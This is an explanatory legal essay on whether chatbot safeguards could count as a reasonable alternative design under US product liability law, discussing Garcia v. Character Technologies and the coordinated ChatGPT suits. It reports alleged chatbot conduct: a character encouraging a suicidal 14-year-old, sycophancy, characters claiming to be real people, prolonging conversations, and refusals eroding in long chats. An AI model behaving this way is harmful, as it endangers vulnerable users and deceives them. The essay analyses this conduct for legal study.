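# Would chatbot safeguards satisfy the reasonable alternative design test?

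## What a plaintiff must prove about a safer design

American product liability law lets people recover money from the companies that made or sold a product that injured them. State courts and legislatures write most of it, so the rules vary by state. Since 2024, families have used it to sue the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes three of these suits, in California, Florida and Colorado. In each, parents allege that long, personal conversations with a chatbot contributed to the death of a child between thirteen and sixteen.

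The parents argue, among other things, that the company could have built its chatbot with better safeguards. A safeguard is any feature of the model or the app meant to prevent harm to users or others, such as a refusal to discuss suicide methods or a link to a crisis line. In many states, this argument fails unless the plaintiff can identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used and whose omission left the product not reasonably safe. Courts developed this requirement in cases about cars, construction machinery and cigarette lighters. Applying it to a chatbot requires some adaptation and assumes that a chatbot is a product, which defendants dispute.

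### Three kinds of defect and two tests for design

American courts sort product defects into three kinds. The California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), still the leading California decision on design, includes an example of each. If one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes, that bottle has a manufacturing defect. An earth-moving machine built exactly as planned, but designed without rear-view mirrors, has a design defect, which every copy of the product shares. A telescope with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter has a warning defect.

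How a defect is labeled affects how much the plaintiff has to prove. Courts and lawyers usually refer to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements don't bind courts, but many courts borrow from them. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that for a manufacturing defect, the plaintiff need only show that the product "departs from its intended design", and doesn't also have to prove that the departure made it unreasonably dangerous.

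A manufacturing defect is easier to prove than a design defect, though the theory fits a chatbot poorly. A plaintiff could argue that the company trained its model to refuse requests for suicide methods, so a reply that supplied them departed from what the company intended. But everyone using a given version talks to the same model, and the same training produced both its good replies and its bad ones. The California court pointed out in *Barker* that comparing one unit with the plans or with other units can't reveal a design defect, because they all have the same design. The same is true of a chatbot, and the parents' suits plead design defect.

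Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective when it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective when its risks outweigh its benefits, judged against what a safer design would cost. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains how courts came to have both. Strict liability, meaning liability for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless, developed in the era of mass production, when most cases concerned a flaw in a single unit. The previous Restatement adopted the consumer expectations test in 1965 against that background. Plaintiffs then began to challenge the design itself, and courts increasingly weighed risks against benefits, which brought back some of the law of negligence.

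O'Neill and Damsky list seven factors in New York's risk-utility test. Jurors consider the product's usefulness to the public and to the individual user, the likelihood of injury, and the availability of a safer design. They also consider whether the maker could have made the product safer while keeping it functional and reasonably priced, how aware the user was of the danger, and whether the maker could spread the cost of the improvement. The availability of a safer design is only one factor in New York's test, but the Restatement makes it a requirement.

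### Section 2(b) and its four questions

The American Law Institute adopted the final text in 1997. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015), an article for defense lawyers, describes the alternative-design requirement as the most notable and controversial part of the work. The requirement is in section 2(b), whose core FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* reproduces. A product has a defective design when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and when leaving the alternative out "renders the product not reasonably safe". That sentence contains four questions:

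1. Was the alternative available at the time?
2. Would it have reduced this harm?
3. What would it have cost, in money and in usefulness?
4. Did its omission make the product not reasonably safe?

Under the commentary *Restatement Third, Torts*, the safer design must have been available at the time of sale. A design that engineers first worked out two years after the sale does not count.

The question about harm concerns the plaintiff's own injury. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a maker can win on this question even if its design was bad. Terri Soule's ankles broke when another car hit her Camaro and its front wheel collapsed into the floor. General Motors argued that a crash of that force would have broken her ankles in any car. The court agreed that the trial judge should have specifically instructed the jury that a defect is not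 a legal cause of injuries if the accident would have caused identical injuries without it. A chatbot company can make a similar argument about a user who was suicidal before the first message, or who could have found the same information with a search engine.

The drawbacks of an alternative design include any new danger it would create. In *Barker*, the maker's experts testified that seat belts would have made the machine more dangerous, because an operator sometimes has to get out fast. In a model jury instruction, New Jersey Courts describes the alternative that a plaintiff needs as "practical, feasible, and safer overall". With chatbots, many of the drawbacks come from false positives, in which a safeguard triggers for someone who was not at risk. A safeguard that stops a suicidal teenager from getting an answer may also stop a novelist, a nurse or a grieving parent.

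Even if the plaintiff has won the other three questions, the question about reasonable safety lets a jury find that a safer option existed but that the maker was still entitled to sell the less safe one. The outcome of a Texas case about lighters depended on that possibility.

### California: the maker must justify the design

Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when his load of lumber seemed to tip. Coworkers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber struck him. His experts said the loader lacked outriggers (extending arms that steady it), a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on the leveling lever and a park position on the transmission. The maker's experts responded to each point. They said no competing loader of similar height came with outriggers, though one rival offered them as an option on a taller model. The jury found for the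 maker by ten votes to two.

The California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had misdescribed the law to the jury, and it used the case to set out both tests. For the risk-utility test, it named five considerations: the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the mechanical feasibility of a safer design, the financial cost of that design, and its adverse consequences for the product and the consumer. The court also held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. It put this burden on the maker because feasibility and cost are technical matters that the maker knows best.

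This gives the plaintiff a large advantage. The maker has to persuade the jury, not just produce some evidence. Proof that it took reasonable care is no defense, because jurors judge the design with hindsight. In a California chatbot case, then, the plaintiff has to prove causation, and the company loses if the evidence on cost and usefulness is evenly balanced. Plaintiffs still tend to propose an alternative design. Soule's experts relied on the frame and bracket of the Ford Mustang, and nearly all the design evidence at trial compared that car with hers.

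California plaintiffs can also use the consumer expectations test, but in *Soule* the court limited it to cases where "the everyday experience of the product's users" is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. The test covers a car that explodes at a stoplight but not the behavior of a wheel bracket in an angled collision, so the trial judge should not have offered it to Soule's jury. The court found the mistake harmless and let the $1.65 million award stand.

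The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows the risk of relying on consumer expectations alone. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in a four-day-old Tesla Model X with the doors open. Her two-year-old climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. Harcourt gave up the risk-utility test before trial and argued only that ordinary people do not expect a toddler to be able to start a car. The court accepted that this may be true, but held that drivers' everyday experience creates no shared assumption about how a car should respond to this kind of misuse, least of all a car as unusual as this one. The trial judge had remarked that she might be right about the defect, but she lost without a jury verdict because she had chosen a test that did not fit.

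Whether the test fits a chatbot is arguable. A plaintiff can argue that it takes no engineering expertise to know that a homework helper should not coach a child in suicide. The company can reply that ordinary users have no settled idea of how a language model should behave after several hundred messages, or how far training can control it. *Harcourt* favors the company on this point, and a careful plaintiff will plead both tests.

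### Florida: an alternative is optional

The Florida Supreme Court declined to follow the Restatement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2015). William Aubin breathed asbestos dust on a building site in the early 1970s and learned in 2008 that he had a fatal cancer. His lawyer told the trial judge that he did not have to present alternative designs, and offered none. Aubin won a judgment of $6,624,150. An appeal court overturned it, partly because it applied the Restatement's section 2(b).

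That appeal court did mention an exception to the requirement. Under the Restatement's official comments, a plaintiff need not show an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning so dangerous and so nearly useless that no rational person who knew the facts would use it. A general-purpose chatbot has too many ordinary uses to qualify. The exception might apply to a narrow product, such as a character built to encourage self-harm.

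The Florida Supreme Court restored Aubin's judgment and rejected the alternative-design requirement. The vote was five to two, according to Goldberg Segalla's *$6.6 Million Verdict Reinstated by Florida's Highest Court*. The court preferred the consumer expectations test, partly because makers help create the expectations that lead people to buy. That reasoning would help a plaintiff whose child used a chatbot that its maker advertised as a caring companion. Both sides may still offer evidence of an alternative design.

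Florida law is less settled than *Aubin* suggests. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) reported a later case in which a medical device maker persuaded the trial judge to give the jury only the risk-utility test. The appeal court upheld that decision, distinguishing *Aubin* because the device was a complex product. A chatbot company in Florida has good reason to make the same argument about its own product.

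### Texas: an alternative is compulsory, and still not enough

In Texas, section 82.005 of the *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the claimant to prove that there was a safer alternative design and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The alternative must be one that would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the control of the maker or seller. The section does not apply to drugs or medical devices, so it would not cover a chatbot that counts as a medical device under federal law.

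Under the test's wording on harm, a plaintiff whose child died need only show that a crisis line would probably have significantly reduced the risk, not that it would certainly have saved the child. The plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the injury.

In the Texas Supreme Court's *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* (1999), a five-year-old took a disposable lighter from her mother's purse and started a fire that badly burned her two-year-old brother. The maker sold lighters with and without child-resistant mechanisms. It did not deny that the mechanism was available at the time or that adding it cost almost nothing. The court held that proof of an available, affordable safer design was "necessary but not sufficient". The family also had to show that the lighter was unreasonably dangerous when its usefulness to its intended adult users was weighed against the risk that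 adults would let children get hold of it. The court wrote that making every product safe for its least capable unintended user would "hold other users hostage to the lowest common denominator".

Chatbot companies can cite that sentence when a safeguard would restrict millions of adults to protect a few people in crisis. It helps them less where their terms allow teenagers, because teenagers are then intended users. The same court refused to give makers of adult products a blanket exemption. The balance includes how often children get access and how badly they are hurt when they do.

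Sources disagree about how many states, like Texas, require proof of an alternative design. The Texas Supreme Court wrote in 1999 that most jurisdictions do. Sharkey writes that the Third Restatement's version of the requirement, section 2(b), "has not been widely adopted", though most courts now use some form of risk-utility test. O'Neill and Damsky find that most states follow the 1965 Restatement. The counts differ partly because a state's courts can decline to adopt section 2(b) and still dismiss most design claims that lack a plausible alternative.

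Some plaintiffs avoid strict liability and sue for negligent design. O'Neill and Damsky give the example of *Maynard v. Snapchat*, about a feature that let a driver record and share her speed while driving more than 100 miles an hour. Georgia's strict liability statute covers only personal property sold as new, which is probably why those plaintiffs pleaded negligence alone. Alternative designs also matter in a negligence claim, because Georgia requires manufacturers to use reasonable care in choosing among possible designs.

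### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent three serious injuries each year, and a jury would value each injury at $1 million. The safeguard would prevent $3 million of harm for $2 million, so it passes.

Now suppose it also interrupts a million people who were never at risk, and that each of them loses something worth $5. That is $5 million of lost usefulness. The full cost is $7 million against the same $3 million of harm, and the safeguard fails. In general, if a safeguard prevents *n* injuries worth *L* each, costs *C* in money and takes away *U* in usefulness, it passes when

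*n* × *L* > *C* + *U*.

With these numbers, the safeguard would have to prevent eight injuries to pass the test again. If engineers targeted it more precisely and got the lost usefulness below $1 million, preventing three injuries would be enough.

Jurors get a list of considerations, not a formula, and there is no agreed dollar value for an interrupted conversation. The arithmetic still helps show the effect of the burden of proof. If neither side has a credible figure for lost usefulness, a Texas claimant loses because they have not shown that the alternative leaves the product's utility substantially intact. On the same evidence in California, the maker loses because it has not shown that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

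The word "substantially" in the Texas statute also suggests comparing the loss with the usefulness of the whole product. If users value the chatbot at $5 billion a year, a loss of $5 million is a thousandth of that, which is hardly a substantial impairment. The safeguard could therefore count as a safer alternative design under section 82.005 and still fail when the jury weighs risk against utility.

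### What can prove feasibility

A rival's product is the most familiar evidence of a safer design. Soule pointed to the Ford Mustang. General Motors answered that the Mustang's design did not suit the Camaro's overall goals and was not clearly safer in every kind of crash, and that at least one newer Ford had adopted the Camaro's layout. Chatbot companies will probably argue, similarly, that a safeguard from a children's app or a therapy app would not suit a general assistant. If no rival has the feature, that helps the maker but does not defeat the claim by itself. Texas law also counts designs within "reasonably achievable scientific knowledge", which can include a design nobody has sold yet.

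Sometimes the maker already sells the safer version, as the lighter company did. Software companies often include the safeguard in the product itself but leave it switched off. Harcourt's Tesla had a feature that required a four-digit code before anyone could drive. She testified that she had not known about it and would have turned it on. When a safeguard is already available as an option, there is little dispute about whether it was feasible. The parties instead argue over whether the company should have made it the default, and how much that would have burdened everybody else.

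Internal documents can show that a company's engineers knew of a risk, proposed a remedy and estimated its cost. They can also defeat a claim that the company made no design choice. In an earlier suit over the asbestos product later at issue in *Aubin*, Union Carbide argued that it sold only a raw mineral, which could not have a design defect. The appeals court rejected this argument, citing the company's marketing literature, which promoted the special process used to make the product. For a chatbot, comparable documents would be pre-release test results, records of safeguards that managers rejected, and measurements of how each version handled conversations about self-harm.

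An expert can also build the alternative and test it. Both sides in *Soule* used crash tests. The obvious equivalent for a chatbot is to rerun the injured user's saved conversations with the safeguard in place. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so the expert has to repeat the test many times and report a rate. And once the safeguard changes a reply, the real user would have written something different in return, so the rest of the saved conversation no longer fits. A replay can show fairly well that a safeguard would have triggered at a particular message, but it can't show what the person would have done next.

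### Later fixes

If a company adds a safeguard after a death, the plaintiff can argue that it could have done so before. Whether the jury hears that argument depends on the court. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of measures taken after an injury when a party offers it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that makers would hesitate to fix their products if the fixes could be used against them. A judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, but may admit it to prove that a precaution was feasible only if the defendant disputes feasibility. A defendant in federal court can therefore often keep a fix from the jury by conceding that it was possible, and then contest causation and cost.

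California's Evidence Code has a similar bar, but it covers only negligence and culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed an accident on a vehicle's aluminum gearbox, and the jury learned that the maker had later switched to malleable iron. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous part in place just to keep an improvement out of evidence in one case.

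The same update can therefore be central evidence in one chatbot case and absent from another. O'Neill and Damsky note that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued in San Francisco's state court, where *Ault* applies to their strict liability claim. The mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was in federal court in Florida. Even in California, a later fix is weak evidence of what was possible a year earlier, because the field changes so fast. It shows what the company could do on the day it shipped the fix, but not how many other users the change annoyed or cut off.

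### When was the chatbot sold?

Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the injury. If a company updates its chatbot every week, many changes will come after the plaintiff opened an account but before the plaintiff was hurt, and the rule does not exclude evidence of those. They do raise the separate question of when the safer design had to be available.

Lull built Barker's loader in 1967 and then gave up control of it, but a chatbot stays on its maker's servers, and the company can change it for every user overnight. Suppose, again with invented dates, that a teenager opens an account in January, the company develops a much better detector of suicidal messages in March, and the teenager dies in June. The detector was available if the time of sale is the date of the last conversations, but not if it is January. A court could also choose the release date of the version that the teenager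 was using. The Texas statute's phrase about when the product "left the control" of the maker fits none of these dates very well, because the company never gave up control.

The date of the harmful conversations seems the best date for judging the design. Lawmakers have a good reason to judge a loader as of the day it leaves the yard, since its maker can no longer change it. That reason does not apply to a company that supplies its current design every time the user types. The objection is that this would turn a rule about design into a duty to keep improving the product, when American law seldom requires makers to refit goods they have already sold. Sharkey partly helps the plaintiff by pointing out that makers already have duties after sale to keep testing and to warn of new dangers. She argues that AI developers cannot test a model before release and then forget about it. But those duties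 fall short of a duty to redesign.

Even if the later date applies, a company needs time to check that a new safeguard works and does not make something else worse, so a method is not a feasible design the day after a research paper describes it. The choice of date matters less in California, where *Barker*'s five considerations do not include a date and jurors may use hindsight. In every state, the plaintiff will need the company's records of which version and settings were running on the days in question.

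### Where a safeguard sits

A chatbot has several layers, and the cost and speed of a change depend on which one the company has to alter. The bottom layer is the model, the network that produces the words. Its makers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to favor some replies over others. The model refuses dangerous requests mostly because of this further training. Changing this behavior is comparatively slow, because training can unintentionally shift other behavior and the company has to test the whole model again.

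Standing instructions are text that the company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. An engineer can rewrite them in minutes, at almost no cost, without changing the model. But the model may not follow them, particularly late in a long conversation.

A classifier is a separate program that runs alongside the model and scores messages for a risk such as self-harm. It can trigger a safeguard, such as blocking a reply or displaying a crisis line. The company chooses the score that triggers the safeguard. A lower threshold identifies more people in danger but also produces more false positives, so the trade-off in the worked example is easiest to measure at this layer.

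The last group of safeguards is in the app's account settings, which include age checks, parental controls, time limits, and whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. These features can work regardless of what the model writes. They are often simple to build, and most of the burden falls on users, who lose convenience or privacy.

Different companies may control different layers. A small firm that rents a model from a large developer usually cannot retrain it, but it can write its own instructions, add a classifier and limit what minors do in the app. For that firm, a better-trained model may not have been an available alternative. Sharkey argues that the developer may still be liable for supplying a defective component, and in *Garcia* the judge let claims go forward on a component theory against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure and money.

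## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product

A jury can compare a chatbot with a safer version under product liability law only if that law covers chatbots. The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The company had asked the judge to dismiss the suit before any evidence came in, so the judge took the mother's allegations, which remain unproven, as true.

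Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that were often romantic and sometimes sexual. He also talked to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. A human therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media.

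His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character Daenerys Targaryen that he could "come home" to her right now. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to do so. He died by suicide that day.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She claimed strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim. She said the founders could renew their objection to being sued in Florida after Garcia had time to gather evidence on it.

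The claims against Google relied partly on its own research. Character Technologies' founders had built an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, while working at Google. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

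### The app and the ideas in it

In Florida, strict liability applies only to a "product". The 1965 Restatement, which Florida follows, doesn't define the word, though it gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Garcia replied that an app can have some features of a service and still be a product in other respects.

Judge Conway considered two lines of cases. In the first, courts refused to treat words, images and ideas as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that any harm came from the game's expressive ideas. In the second line, courts treated software as a product when the complaint was about how it worked. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver said the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial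 court let the product claim proceed because it arose from the app and not from any idea the app conveyed.

Garcia's complaint concerned both the app's content and its design. She objected to the sexual conversations and to what the characters had said about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent material. The judge held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge reasoned that although conversations may have been what finally harmed Sewell, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

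The ruling is therefore limited to certain claims. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, read it as treating the app as a product as long as the defect arises from its design. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts now tend to ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component or safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. That approach suits the reasonable alternative design test, because a plaintiff who proposes an alternative design already has to name a feature.

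### Which safeguards count as design

An age check is plainly a design feature, and so is a session limit, which caps how long or how often a person can use a chatbot. Both work the same way whatever the chatbot says, and a company could add either to a chess app.

Crisis handoff, which moves an at-risk user to human help, is also a fairly safe alternative design for plaintiffs to propose. The software has to read the user's messages to know when to act, but the handoff doesn't bar the chatbot from expressing any idea.

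Changes to the chatbot's own replies are harder to classify because the proposed alternative consists of different words. One example is refusal persistence, a model's ability to keep declining a dangerous request when the user rephrases it, gives a new reason or talks for hours. Another is reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

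A company can argue that the distinction between design and content fails here, because any complaint about content can be reworded as a complaint about the design that let it through. A bereaved parent could say that a novel was defective because the publisher had no process for removing a passage about suicide, but courts would treat that as a claim about the passage. If jurors can decide that a model should have answered differently, they are judging its words, and the next jury may disapprove of its political statements or its advice on religion.

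The plaintiffs' best answer is that nobody at the company wrote the reply. Unlike a novelist, who chooses each sentence, a chatbot company chooses training methods, instructions and thresholds that affect millions of replies it will never read. An expert could measure the results of those choices, for example by testing how often a model refuses to give suicide methods at the first message and at the three-hundredth. If the company already wants the model to refuse, the jury only has to decide whether the company should have made its own rule work reliably in long conversations, not which ideas are acceptable.

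That answer is persuasive for refusal persistence but less so for sycophancy, where a jury may have to decide how firmly a chatbot should contradict a user's beliefs. Judge Conway's examples give plaintiffs some support, because two of her four design features affect what users read. One is an option to exclude indecent material, which is a content filter. The other is human mannerisms, which in the complaint include hesitations such as "Uhm". She separately let Garcia pursue a deceptive-practices claim over characters that insisted they were real people. She did not explain why a chatbot's manner of speaking is design while its remarks about suicide are content.

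Another difficulty in *Garcia* is that the safeguards easiest to classify as design may be the hardest to connect to the death. An age check alone would have admitted a 14-year-old to an app rated for twelve and over, so it would have helped only if the company had also treated teenagers differently, as Character.AI later did. A session limit might have reduced months of dependence, but it probably would not have interrupted a final exchange of only a few messages. A safeguard that changed the final reply could have mattered more, but it would have needed to recognize "come home" as a possible reference to suicide, which is difficult without the earlier conversations.

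A separate objection is that language models do not suit design-defect law at all. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises it by quoting Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. If no line of code produced the harmful reply, the argument goes, a plaintiff can't point to the part that should have been different.

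This objection is insufficient because a plaintiff has to show that a feasible change would have reduced the risk, and tests can show that even if no one can explain any single reply. Drug makers often know that a drug works before they know how. The objection also doesn't apply to safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier or a session limit.

### Whether the output is speech

The First Amendment limits the power of courts to award damages for speech and of legislatures to ban it. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer vendor in an earlier case, in which the US Supreme Court had allowed the vendor to assert the rights of young men who could not legally buy its beer.

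But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music. She thought they had not explained how words assembled by a language model do the same. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves it to a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

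The ruling leaves open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and the company could have argued the point again with evidence. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts the judge's skepticism with a Georgia state court ruling, which suggested that such output could be expressive speech.

The think tank AEI published a critique arguing that Barrett's example was the wrong one. She was writing about software that removes other people's posts, while *Garcia* concerned new words generated for a user. The critique also pointed out that the rights at stake belonged to users, not to the company. This second point is a good one, because once the judge had accepted that listeners have rights of their own, the absence of a human speaker should have mattered less. But listeners only have a right to receive speech, so someone still has to explain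 why a chatbot's output counts as speech.

Even if a chatbot's output qualifies as speech, the company doesn't automatically win. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, law professor Mary Anne Franks says that some speech has no constitutional protection and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. The article also includes the opposing concern that creators should not have to fear juries just because a tiny fraction of their audience does something harmful.

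The strength of the defense also depends on the safeguard. Judges scrutinize rules based on the content of speech more strictly than rules that apply regardless of content. A verdict that a company should have capped teenagers' hours would restrict some access to speech without singling out any message. The defense is stronger against a verdict that a model should have disagreed with a user, because that comes much closer to dictating a message.

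This defense can also conflict with the one based on Amodei's remark. A chatbot company that claims protection for its own expression needs to show that its people shaped what the model says, but it may want to resist a design claim by stressing how little control they had over any given reply. Relying on users' rights avoids some of this conflict, which may be why Character Technologies did so.

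### No appeal, then a settlement

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, explains. Character Technologies asked for an early appeal, and FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that uncertainty about a new technology discourages expression and that early decisions shape later law. According to Mealey's *Family* (2025), the family answered that the speech question might be important but that resolving it would do little to advance their negligence and wrongful death claims.

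In July 2025, Judge Conway refused to let Character.AI and Google appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons: the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed the ruling, and that court would have to examine the family's factual allegations as well as the law.

The parties then settled. A filing of January 7, 2026 covered Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The terms are not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen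 the case for good cause.

The case settled before any jury heard evidence about a safer Character.AI. The May 2025 ruling remains one trial judge's view of Florida law at the earliest stage of a case, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. The ruling did not test an alternative design because Florida does not require plaintiffs to prove one, and at that stage Garcia only had to allege a plausible defect.

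### "A software-based service"

OpenAI is making a similar service argument. National Law Review reports that the company describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated California cases. The argument has some force because users never receive a copy of the model. They send messages to OpenAI's computers and get replies composed for them, which is more like consulting an adviser than buying a ladder. OpenAI can also cite *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), in which a California trial court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product".

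Plaintiffs can reply that an adviser adapts a service to each client, while OpenAI supplies the same model to millions of people who have no say in its design. The court in *Jacobs* also did not consider whether particular features, such as recommendation algorithms, might be products. A federal judge in California considered that question in the social media addiction litigation and found that some features were similar enough to tangible goods to support product claims. The Third Restatement permits this approach because it counts intangible things as products when people distribute and use them much like goods. A customer also does not have to own the product. Judge Conway noted that Florida had already extended strict liability to companies that lease goods.

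If ChatGPT is a service and not a product, strict liability would not apply. Plaintiffs would lose the shifted burden of proof in *Barker* and have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. They also could no longer rely on *Ault* to show the jury OpenAI's later fixes.

Plaintiffs would still have a negligence case if a court held that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. In *Garcia*, the judge let the negligence claim proceed because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Leaving out a feasible safeguard is good evidence of carelessness whichever way the chatbot is classified.

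### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. It bars treating a provider as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", as quoted by the law firm Houston Harbaugh. National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230, as social media companies have done successfully.

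A chatbot company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to what users type. Character.AI could add that users write many of the characters. Plaintiffs reply that the company's own model composes the answer, so no other provider supplied it. Garcia's complaint already alleged that even custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Plaintiffs can also say, as in the social media cases, that they are suing over a design feature rather than a decision to publish.

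Section 230 looks like the weakest of the three defenses when a claim concerns a chatbot's own replies. It is more plausible when the chatbot reproduces a passage from someone else's website, or when a character description written by a user accounts for the harmful part of a conversation. It has little bearing on claims about a missing age check or session limit, because those claims do not depend on who wrote the text.

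### Where the coordinated ChatGPT cases stand

The California courts may be the next to rule on these defenses. In November 2025, a group of plaintiffs asked to bring eight suits against OpenAI before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, but two other plaintiffs opposed it, including the father in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), and four newer suits brought the total to twelve. These are the coordinated ChatGPT cases, formally Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that coordination is meant to streamline pretrial work on shared claims that GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, was defective.

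In their request, the plaintiffs described the defects almost entirely as features: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, persistent efforts to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. Under Judge Conway's distinction, the memory and constant availability are clearly design. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the sycophancy is content.

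Judge Murphy's order also paused further challenges to the complaints until the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, took over. There were about two dozen cases by the July 24 hearing. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In early August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

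In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more San Francisco suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's ChatGPT sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

Suits elsewhere are also at an early stage. In April, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that a related state case should displace it, so the decision did not concern ChatGPT's design. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty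 to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Public reports through early December 2026 show no ruling on the complaints in the coordinated cases and no trial date. No court has yet decided, on the merits, whether a chatbot company should have used a particular alternative design. Plaintiffs may get useful evidence before one does because, as Chambers notes, a defendant that wins on the law may first have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

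## Raine v. OpenAI: refusals that hold through a long conversation

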